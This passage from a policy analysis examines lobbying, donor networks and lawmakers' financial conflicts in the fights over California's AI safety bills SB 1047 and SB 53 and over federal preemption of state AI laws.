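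| Catastrophic harms are hypothetical | Lofgren, Aug. 7; eight members, Aug. 15 | NetChoice coalition, August |
| The federal government should set the rules | Lofgren and Eshoo, Aug. 19 | CalChamber coalition, March 26; OpenAI, Aug. 21 |
| Developers would leave California | Lofgren, Aug. 7 | CalChamber coalition, March 26; Andreessen Horowitz, Aug. 2; OpenAI, Aug. 21 |
| The US could lose its lead over China | Lofgren and Eshoo, Aug. 19 | Andreessen Horowitz, Aug. 2; OpenAI, Aug. 21 |

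The overlap is large, and on most points an industry group wrote first. Lobbyists could have persuaded the lawmakers, but both could also have noticed the same problems in the bill or listened to the same academics. We can't tell which happened from the order of the letters.

Shared wording would be better evidence, and two industry letters on SB 1047 provide an example. The CalChamber coalition wrote in March that the bill "would likely result in confusion about the correct standards to apply". In August the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote that it "would likely result in confusion regarding applicable standards". Both groups also complained of extra burdens without matching gains in safety and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations". The NVCA almost certainly worked from the earlier letter or a common template.

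Lofgren's letter to Wiener shares no such passage with the CalChamber or Andreessen Horowitz letters. The closest link is a footnote. She and Andreessen Horowitz, writing five days apart, cite the same article in The Verge about Meta withholding a model from Europe. The article was less than three weeks old and was directly relevant, so her staff could easily have found it themselves.

Where copying is visible, it is mostly the industry copying the lawmakers. Two days after Lofgren wrote to Wiener, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded her and repeated her sentence about missing guidance almost word for word. OpenAI quoted her twice, and *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* cited both her and Khanna. As a Democrat on a science committee, she was a useful authority for companies to cite. Those companies may still have briefed her first. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff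 "constantly communicate" about AI risks with academics, civil society groups, companies and venture capital, but there is no public account of what anyone said.

An AI lobbyist would have been unlikely to suggest some of what the lawmakers wrote. Lofgren criticized the bill for neglecting environmental damage and job losses. She and Eshoo warned that the largest AI companies might use their influence over regulators to protect their power. They also backed the bill's whistleblower protections, citing a news report of allegations that OpenAI had illegally barred staff from raising safety concerns. These passages are decent evidence that the members' offices did some of their own thinking, though a legislator can disagree with an industry on several points and still take its advice on the most important one.

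As with the Austin trip, showing that a company persuaded Lofgren would take earlier drafts or private messages, such as a company memo containing a sentence that later appeared under her name. Meeting records would help less, because they show only who talked. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, so outsiders would probably need a leak or the members' cooperation to get any of this evidence.

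A shared mistake can also reveal a common source, since two people are less likely to invent the same error than to notice the same fact. Wiener thought Lofgren had misdescribed the shutdown rule, and Andreessen Horowitz had made a complaint similar to hers about the rule five days earlier. But the firm defended its reading from the bill's text, arguing that the exception for models outside a developer's control covered only modified copies. That makes the disagreement a dispute over drafting rather than a copied error.

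Lawmakers may also have political or family motives for opposing a bill. Pelosi's household owned technology shares, but reporters in 2024 also asked about her family's political plans, because Wiener was expected to run for her seat, possibly against her daughter Christine. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* quotes Pelosi as saying her opposition "has nothing to do with elections". A politician can have a family reason, a financial reason and a sincere objection at once, and her public statements would look the same whichever mattered most.

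### A patchwork of state laws, and China

Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have relied more on the argument that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He compares AI with the internet of the 1990s, which in his view flourished because Washington regulated it lightly, and he argues that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies while China catches up. Jay Obernolte, who founded a video game company before entering Congress, puts more emphasis on small businesses, arguing that two people starting a company can't hire lawyers in every state the way Google can.

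Companies make the same case. OpenAI (2025) warned in a letter to Newsom that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety, and mentioned 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures that year. That number overstates the problem for frontier models, because most bills never pass and many AI bills concern things like chatbots for children or software that screens job applicants. Trahan's office listed only three state frontier laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace.

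The argument about small companies is strongest for those other laws. A startup that sells hiring software in twenty states may have to comply with twenty sets of rules. Frontier laws mostly exempt startups through their thresholds, so duplicate frontier rules fall mainly on the companies that can best afford lawyers. Open models are a partial exception, because a law that binds only Meta can still affect the small companies that build on Meta's models.

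Critics of preemption accept part of the argument for it. A bipartisan group of California legislators opposed the moratorium in May 2025 but wrote that they "recognize the undesirability" of a patchwork of state laws, as quoted in California Assembly Democrats' *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). They objected that states would lose their power to protect people before Congress had put anything in its place. California Democrats in the House also opposed the moratorium, in a letter led by Rep. Matsui's office. Someone can consistently want Congress to write the rules and still reject a federal law that blocks state rules without replacing them.

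The Great American AI Act partly met this objection by pairing federal duties with a three-year limit on state laws. It also had a Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, which makes it harder to dismiss the patchwork argument as a Republican excuse for having no rules. In *State Lawmakers Letter GAAIA State AI Law Preemption* (2026), state legislators still objected, telling Congress that the bill would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" while the technology was changing fast. According to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, unions and consumer groups also asked party leaders to reject it. Bipartisan support shows that the argument persuades people in both parties, but it doesn't show that the federal rules justify three years without new state ones.

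The point about China depends on how much a given law would slow American developers. Publishing a safety plan probably costs a company with billions of dollars in revenue very little, but giving a government the power to halt a model could delay the company by months. Lofgren and Eshoo, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI all invoked China against SB 1047 without estimating the delay it would cause, so a reader can't tell from their letters whether the bill threatened the American lead or only inconvenienced the leading companies.

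### Speaking for a district's employers

Khanna opposed SB 1047 "as the representative from Silicon Valley" in a statement included in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. The phrase is a defense of his opposition, since protecting local employers is part of a legislator's job. Voters expect a member from a farming district to defend farmers, and few would call that corrupt. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

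This defense applies to fewer of the members than it first appears to. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, but the other five signers came from San Diego, Sacramento and the Los Angeles area, including Orange County. Lofgren wrote mainly as the Science Committee's senior Democrat rather than as San Jose's representative, and she and Eshoo called the bill's approach "adverse to the national interest". In making that argument they claimed expertise, which the members have to support with evidence about AI rather than about local jobs. Pelosi and Wiener both represented San Francisco and took opposite sides.

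Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the members had misjudged what their constituents wanted. Gandhi wrote *Setting the Record Straight* for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He cited a poll in which 77% of likely California voters supported the bill, and told the members that their opposition stood "in stark contrast to what your constituents actually want". The poll is evidence against the claim that the public supported the veto. It is a weaker guide to what a representative should do, because it covered the whole state and few respondents could have known how the bill treated someone who modifies an open model. Legislators have staff and committee hearings partly to form views on details that voters have no time to study.

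The word "district" in Gandhi's argument is ambiguous, because a company's executives, engineers and neighbors may want different laws. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which several of their employers opposed. A legislator who hears only from a company's policy office and then claims to speak for the district is representing only part of it.

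### Lobbying as help for allies

The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff offered a different reason to doubt that lobbying changes minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) starts from the observation that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if the purpose were persuasion. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists are there to help. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for, and lobbyists give their allies research, political intelligence and labor so that they can do more on an issue they already care about.

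The theory borrows a simple model from economics. Suppose a legislator wants progress on two issues and has *T* hours of staff time. If a unit of progress takes *a* hours on AI and *b* hours on housing, the office can achieve any combination of *x* units on AI and *y* on housing that satisfies

*ax* + *by* ≤ *T*.

Persuasion would change how much the legislator values progress on AI compared with other issues, or which direction on AI counts as progress. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, the lobbyist leaves those preferences alone and reduces the work that progress on AI takes. For example, an office with 100 spare hours might need 50 of them to analyze SB 1047. If a trade group's lawyers provide an analysis that the staff can check in 10 hours, the office has 90 hours left for writing to the governor, briefing colleagues or working on housing. The legislator does more on AI without changing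 their mind about anything. A legislator who opposed the trade group would have no use for the analysis.

The theory implies that even if Lofgren's staff met frequently with venture capitalists in August 2024, the meetings would not show that the investors had changed her position, because they might have sought her out for already holding it. The same reasoning applies to the other side. Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of an AI safety nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047 and defended it publicly. Shared views would be enough to explain why they helped Wiener, without assuming that they bought his support.

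Critics can accept all of this and still object to the result. If companies can pay for far more analysis than advocacy groups can, legislators who agree with the companies will get more done than equally sincere colleagues who don't. The law then moves toward the side with more lobbyists, even though nobody has changed a vote for money. On this theory, Public Citizen's finding that business accounted for 82% of AI lobbying relationships in 2025 is more worrying than it would be if lobbying had no effect.

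The theory also takes a legislator's preferences as given. That is reasonable for gun control or farm subsidies, where most members of Congress arrive with a position. But few members in 2023 are likely to have had a settled view on who should be liable when a stranger modifies an open AI model. Lofgren may be an exception, because her committee had held fifteen hearings on AI risks since 2019. If a member was new to the subject, the people who gave the first briefing may have helped form the views that later made the member a useful ally to lobbyists.

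## The case that AI safety bills serve large labs and their donors

Opponents of AI safety bills argue that strict rules would protect the largest AI companies from competition, and that a small group of wealthy donors pays for much of the campaign for such rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

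Many people distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when he asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023. A year later, critics of SB 1047, including Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng, the founder of the Google Brain research team, attacked the bill on similar grounds. They warned that it could leave power over AI with a few rich companies and hurt startups and open-source developers, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024).

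### How a rule can protect the companies it binds

George Stigler argued in 1971 that a company might want to be regulated because governments can do things for an industry that it can't do for itself, such as paying subsidies, fixing prices, holding back substitute products and keeping out new competitors. He expected rules to serve the interests of whoever could organize to get them. He found, for example, that in the 1930s American states with more trucks on their farms tended to allow heavier trucks on their roads.

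An AI law could keep competitors out through the cost of compliance. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) points out that complying with regulation has large fixed costs, which big companies can more easily afford. Suppose writing a safety plan, hiring an auditor and reporting incidents costs every developer the same amount *F* each year. A company with revenue *R* then spends a share *F*/*R* of its revenue on compliance.

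The table sets *F* at $2 million, an invented figure. The startup and the mid-sized developer are also invented, but Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Burden if everyone must comply | Burden if firms under $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
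| Startup | $20 million | 10% | None |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Without an exemption, the rule could wipe out the startup's profit, while the cost to Anthropic would be negligible. Anthropic could even profit from the rule. If the rule deterred competitors who would have taken 0.1% of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic would keep $65 million in revenue. At a 20% profit margin, that is $13 million in profit, more than six times the cost of complying.

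The last column shows why size thresholds matter to this argument. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version had a $100 million threshold, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic's chief executive wrote in his reply to Sacks, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), that the company supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it. A company trying to keep startups out of the market wouldn't normally ask the legislature to exempt them.

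The mid-sized developer still bears about a hundred times Anthropic's burden, so some of the capture argument holds even with the exemption. But a burden of a third of one percent of revenue is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford to train a frontier model.

Delay could be a more serious barrier than paperwork. In August 2026 Sacks said a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses, and would make companies wait for their models to be tested and approved. A startup with one model and a year's cash might not survive that wait, while a large company can keep selling its last model. This is a good argument against licensing, but SB 53 requires developers to publish their plans, not to wait for approval. Kahn also doubts that regulation has to destroy competition. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its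 food safety rules, which big chains probably find easier to follow than small restaurants do.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover far more models, including those of smaller firms that may not be able to comply. This is a problem for bills that rely on computing power alone, but a revenue threshold continues to exempt a small company however much computing power it uses.

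Large companies may also benefit from the content of a rule. Dickinson observes that they often promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to meet them. SB 53 fits this description quite well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required one, so the law required less change from them than from any large competitor that had no framework.

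### Which companies supported the bills

Most of the large labs opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that the bill served them. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it and Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author favored the bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is usually critical of the technology industry, also wrote that large parts of the industry fought this narrow bill "with all their might".

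Anthropic was hesitant about SB 1047. In June 2024 Amodei said that the regulation in the bill was coming too early. On August 21, after the legislature made changes that Anthropic helped influence, he told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that "we are not certain of this" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). A year later Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53, according to The Decoder.

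Sacks could answer that he is accusing only Anthropic. The company had already invested in safety work, so a safety law might cost its competitors more. But if Anthropic wanted to use SB 1047 to hurt competitors, it is odd that it withheld its support and pushed for changes. Another possible answer is that the labs disliked SB 1047's liability provisions but would still welcome a licensing system. That may be true, but then the capture theory applies only to some safety rules, and supporters of the theory have to show that a given bill contains such rules.

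Share prices provide another rough test of whether SB 1047 would have protected large companies. Their shares should have fallen when Newsom vetoed the bill if it would have protected them, and risen if it would have seriously harmed them. Astral Codex Ten found that Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft gained about 0.5% on average that day, the same as the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33%, so the veto should have moved prices by about a third of the bill's full expected effect.

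This is decent evidence against the most dramatic predictions on both sides, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. A bill worth $300 million to Microsoft would have changed the company's value, about $3 trillion, by 0.01%, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares.

The industry's history also counts against the theory. Ball writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades", though he notes they have been good at exploiting existing rules. Google may be one exception. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, as a template for AI regulation, and some analysts think he did so because the law had hurt Google's smaller competitors more than Google.

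Ball worries more about other interest groups. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies could lobby a central AI regulator for rules that protect their work from AI, such as requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. His case against a central regulator therefore doesn't depend on Sacks being right about Anthropic.

### The donors behind the advocates

The other part of the charge concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded a group whose members pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Some of the movement's supporters came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity and began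 funding work to prevent that.

The largest funder in the effective altruism movement is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also funds groups that supported SB 1047, were early investors in Anthropic.

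Sacks calls these organizations the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and describes a $1 billion campaign. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who documented hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. If she is right, a legislator could easily overestimate a bill's independent support. For example, five organizations might send letters about the same danger and cite research from a sixth, when one foundation funds all six.

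Some versions of the charge claim more than this. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that opposes the network, says that Coefficient Giving has given $3.9 billion in grants. But the foundation also funds malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so the total is a poor measure of its spending on AI. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student-run Stanford Review, describes a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down, but nearly all advocacy campaigns are planned in advance, and trade associations exist to coordinate them.

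Sacks also argues that the network manufactured the public's distrust of AI. The administration in a sense tested that idea in September 2026, when officials attacked effective altruism by name and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Public hostility to AI seems to have grown since then, according to Forlini, who cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Donors may have helped spread this concern, but news of AI incidents and people's own experience with the technology are simpler explanations for why it is so common.

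The donors' financial interest may soon be harder to dismiss. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on what those companies are worth. Pirate Wires, a publication critical of the movement, expects much of the new money to pass through a few organizations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

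It is less obvious what these donors would want from the law. An employee who has promised Anthropic shares to charity can give away more if the share price rises. That is a reason to support rules that hurt Anthropic's competitors, but also to oppose rules that slow Anthropic down. Sacks's argument works only if the rules hurt competitors more than they hurt Anthropic, and the exemptions in SB 53 make that doubtful.

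### Dan Hendrycks and his shares

The clearest personal conflict of interest among SB 1047's supporters involved Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who runs the Center for AI Safety. While the center campaigned for the bill, he owned shares in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. A law requiring safety tests could have brought Gray Swan more customers. After critics pointed out the conflict, he gave up the shares.

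People sometimes say the Gray Swan stake that Hendrycks gave up was worth $20 million. Astral Codex Ten originally gave that figure but corrected it in a footnote. The stake was worth far less, and the $20 million refers to xAI shares that Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, says he turned down.

The critics were right that Hendrycks's shares gave him a conflict of interest. Giving them up ended that conflict, much as selling them would for an executive official under section 208. He kept supporting the bill afterward, which suggests that the shares weren't his main reason, though abandoning it then would have damaged his reputation. He also still advised xAI, whose owner endorsed the bill, and his center still had money from Open Philanthropy.

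### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), warned that the network could crowd out other concerns about AI and benefit the leading companies tied to it. The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. It is a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year government placements (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023).

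Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was promoting a licensing system that only a few companies could satisfy, which "concentrates existing monopolies". If she is right, the donors would be helping large labs get the kind of rule that Stigler's theory predicts. An Open Philanthropy spokesman said the foundation was separate from Horizon and denied that it had a say in selecting or placing fellows.

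Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO also criticized the arrangement. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports his view that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. POGO objects to industry access as well.

A full-time fellow works about 2,000 hours a year inside a government office, so a fellowship gives its funder far more opportunity for influence than the three-day Austin trip gave technology companies. In Hall and Deardorff's terms, the fellowship is a subsidy that the office can use only for work on AI. The office also gains expertise that it might otherwise have to get from a company's lobbyist.

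As in Austin, the evidence of access is much stronger than the evidence of results. No public record shows that a Horizon fellow changed a particular bill. The evidence about think tanks is somewhat stronger. Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation and once sat on Horizon's advisory board, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a coming executive action. He may have exaggerated to encourage his staff, but his claim was about specific policies.

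### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI tried to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. In August 2025 it served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode, a nonprofit co-sponsoring SB 53, and the other to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. Encode had three full-time employees, as Goldman (2025) noted in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. In October Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill.

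Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding in the company's lawsuit with Elon Musk. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments about making it consistent with other standards. OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because he owned a competitor and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side in the lawsuit.

The scope of the requests is harder to defend. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, said he received a nearly identical subpoena. The Decoder reports that the subpoena demanded all of his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said he would happily have answered a simple question about whether Musk funded him, and that he wished Musk did. A list of donors would have answered that question without exposing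 his conversations with legislators.

OpenAI could demand private communications only because it was in a lawsuit, and a nonprofit has no similar way to read OpenAI's messages to Newsom's office. Even a group that has done nothing wrong has to pay a lawyer to respond, and may hesitate to support the next bill.

### Safety work as a way to avoid regulation

Some academics share Sacks's suspicion of corporate safety talk but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety practices to steer governments away from binding rules. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu's work on file-sharing services such as Napster, which distinguished technology that helps a company avoid existing law from efforts, mainly lobbying, to change the law. Yew and Judge argue that safety technology can also serve the same purpose as lobbying.

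Their best example is safety evaluations, which companies run to see whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise, but they also describe the science of evaluations as too new to put into law. In his letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that this newness "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities work with the companies to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more credible and a law seem less urgent.

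Yew and Judge make similar arguments about two other practices. Companies describe open models as a public good and ask for exemptions, as the AI Alliance, an industry-backed coalition, did on SB 1047. Companies also advertise methods in which one AI system supervises another. These methods can make it harder to tell who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The companies' conduct in California fits this account better than it fits Sacks's. If the labs wanted costly mandatory rules to keep competitors out, more of them should have welcomed SB 1047. Anthropic became more supportive of regulation as the bills became less prescriptive. Amodei told KQED that SB 1047's tests could have been too rigid and would quickly have become outdated, though he also thought SB 53 could go further.

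But the theory is hard to disprove, because critics can read a company's safety tests as an attempt to head off regulation and the absence of tests as recklessness. Amodei may also have been right about the science in 2024, when Lofgren made much the same objection. Yew and Judge claim only that governments should consider who else the practices benefit, not that the practices fail to protect people.

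### Applying one standard to both sides

Each side tends to notice the other's financial interests before its own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* said that Marc Andreessen's campaign against regulation also benefits his firm's enormous AI portfolio. Critics of Hendrycks objected to his shares in Gray Swan, but the members of Congress who cited Fei-Fei Li in opposing SB 1047 didn't mention her startup's funding from Andreessen Horowitz.

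A fair test for all of these people and organizations is whether they would gain financially if the law went the way they recommend. Hendrycks might have gained before he gave up his shares. Andreessen Horowitz probably gains from lighter rules, since it owns stakes in many AI companies. Whether Anthropic would gain depends on the bill. A foundation whose money came from Facebook has less to gain from an AI safety law than a company the law would bind, but its donors' investments in Anthropic mean it can't claim to have no interest.

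Access should be judged separately from financial gain, because a donor with nothing to gain can still have too much influence. Anyone who thinks the Austin trip gave companies an unfair advantage should also worry about a foundation that pays for congressional staff. Congress's need for expertise may justify the fellows, but Google's engineers have expertise too. Disclosure would help in both cases, but it wouldn't make the two sides equal. Business still does most of the lobbying on AI, and many groups on the other side exist only because a few rich people pay for them.

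The safety movement's own critics suspect that its money pushes it in a different direction from the one Sacks describes. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. In the same magazine, Hendrycks also criticizes the movement's allies inside the industry, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction. If these critics are right, donors with Anthropic shares are more likely to settle for weak rules than to demand rules that only Anthropic could follow.

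## Do investments and donations predict how lawmakers act?

If owning AI shares sways legislators, those who own them should oppose AI regulation more often than similar colleagues who don't. The same should hold for industry donations. Reporters and watchdog groups have gathered much more evidence about what legislators own than about whether the owners behave differently.

### Who in Congress owns AI shares

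The widest count comes from Sludge. In *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry*, Moore (2026) used financial disclosures to find AI investments in the households of at least 105 members, about one in five. Households included the member, a spouse and any dependent children. The investments were worth $75 million to $287 million in total. A month later, in *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom*, Moore and Shaw (2026) counted 106 members, with investments worth $82.8 million to $325 million in total. The ranges are wide because members report values in bands.

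The count covers AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers, data center companies and specialized AI firms. Six companies make up more than half of the total value. Anyone with Amazon shares counts as an AI investor, even if they bought the shares for the online store. Moore notes that most large technology companies don't report all their AI revenue separately. Nvidia shares are more clearly an AI investment, since over 92% of the company's latest quarterly revenue came from data centers. But frontier bills put no duties on chipmakers, so the bills would hurt Nvidia only if developers bought fewer chips.

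The table lists some of the investments Moore and Shaw describe.

| Member | Household's AI investments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi (D-CA) | $28.4 million to $134.9 million | Former House speaker |
| Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) | $8.5 million to $38 million | Co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission |
| Rob Bresnahan (R-PA) | Up to $4.5 million | First-term House member |
| Kevin Hern (R-OK) | Up to $3.8 million | Senator since November 30, 2026; previously chair of the House Republican Policy Committee |
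| Lisa McClain (R-MI) | Up to $515,000 bought since December 2025 | Chair of the House Republican Conference |
| April McClain Delaney (D-MD) | Up to $500,000 in an AI drug company | Member of the House Science Committee |

Pelosi's and Gottheimer's households account for about half of the total. The other 104 households average between $440,000 and $1.5 million each. McClain's investments are small by comparison but more closely tied to frontier AI, because her husband bought up to $250,000 of private stock in xAI, a company that a bill on frontier AI could regulate directly. He bought the stock days before the Pentagon announced a major deal with xAI.

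At least 44 of the investors sit on committees that handle AI safety, consumer protection, chips or trade with China. Moore and Shaw also report that around one in five members of the key committees own AI shares, about the same proportion as in Congress overall, so investors do not seem to be concentrated on those committees.

Members usually say someone else picks their stocks. Rep. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, bought up to $30,000 of stock in two companies that supply or build data centers. Hayes (2026), in *NJ Rep. Kean acquired more data center stocks*, quotes him as saying, "I do not direct, influence, approve or participate in a single investment decision." Rep. Gil Cisneros, a California Democrat, told NOTUS for *Nvidia Won Trump’s Favor. These Federal Lawmakers Stand to Profit* that he and his wife had always used outside advisers.

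Lawmakers who let someone else choose their trades can't use secret information to time them, but they can still have a conflict of interest if they know what they own. Kean called his arrangement "completely blind", but his public reports list the trades by company, so he can look up what he owns before he votes. A blind trust prevents this only if the trustee keeps the purchases secret and has sold whatever the lawmaker put in at the start.

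### Pelosi and SB 1047

Supporters of SB 1047 made the best-known charge of this kind. After Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian that Pelosi's statement against it had probably ensured its defeat. He cited her financial disclosure for 2023, which showed that her husband, Paul, held between $16 million and $80 million of shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google and Microsoft each either opposed new duties on their AI businesses or had invested in a company that did. Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, reposted the article on its website.

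Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* also raised Pelosi's portfolio, but only as one possible motive. Its "boring explanation" was that she represents San Francisco and has many friends and donors who invest in technology. It presented her investments as a more conspiratorial explanation, and a plan to deny Wiener a victory before he ran for her seat as a still more conspiratorial one.

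When Lovely asked about a conflict of interest, Pelosi's spokesperson replied that Pelosi "does not own any stocks" and had no prior knowledge of any transactions or later involvement in them. The claim about ownership is a weak defense because California law generally treats what a couple acquires during a marriage as belonging to both of them, unless they agree otherwise, and section 208 makes executive officials treat a spouse's investments like their own. The claim about transactions doesn't address whether the holdings themselves created a conflict, since Pelosi could have stayed out of every trade and still known that her household had at least $16 million in four companies with a stake in AI policy.

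So Pelosi had a conflict of interest, but as a member of Congress she could only comment on SB 1047, which was a state bill. Even a strict rule against voting on one's own investments would not have affected her. Most Democrats in Sacramento also did not follow her advice, since both chambers passed the bill by wide margins about two weeks after her statement. She might have persuaded Newsom, but he has never attributed his veto to her.

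Pelosi's record on this one bill can't show whether the shares mattered. She cited the letter from the eight California members and Fei-Fei Li's op-ed, so she could have reached her position without thinking about her husband's portfolio. Companies in her district also opposed the bill. A case would reveal more if her investments favored one side while her party, district and earlier statements all favored the other.

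### The donors behind the SB 1047 letter and the veto

Lovely also reported that Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, the first three names on the members' letter, had together taken more than $4 million from the technology industry over their careers, nearly $1 million of it from Google. He noted that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the letter, and that Lofgren's daughter was a lawyer for Google.

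Eshoo entered Congress in 1993, Lofgren in 1995 and Khanna in 2017, so the $4 million comes to only roughly $60,000 per member for each year in office. Totals like these combine gifts from a company's political action committee with gifts from its employees, and in Silicon Valley many of those employees are also constituents. The partner's early copy of the letter is better evidence of contact between the firm and the members' offices, although someone could have sent it to him after the members finished it.

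Newsom's donors matter more, because he could stop the bill by himself. According to Astral Codex Ten, technology investor Ron Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election, rallied other technology leaders against the recall, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Newsom had reason to be grateful to Conway, but the author, who supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources, says he doesn't fully understand why Conway opposed it. He thinks Conway may simply have believed the bill would harm innovation, and Newsom could have believed that too.

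### Gottheimer, Khanna and the exceptions

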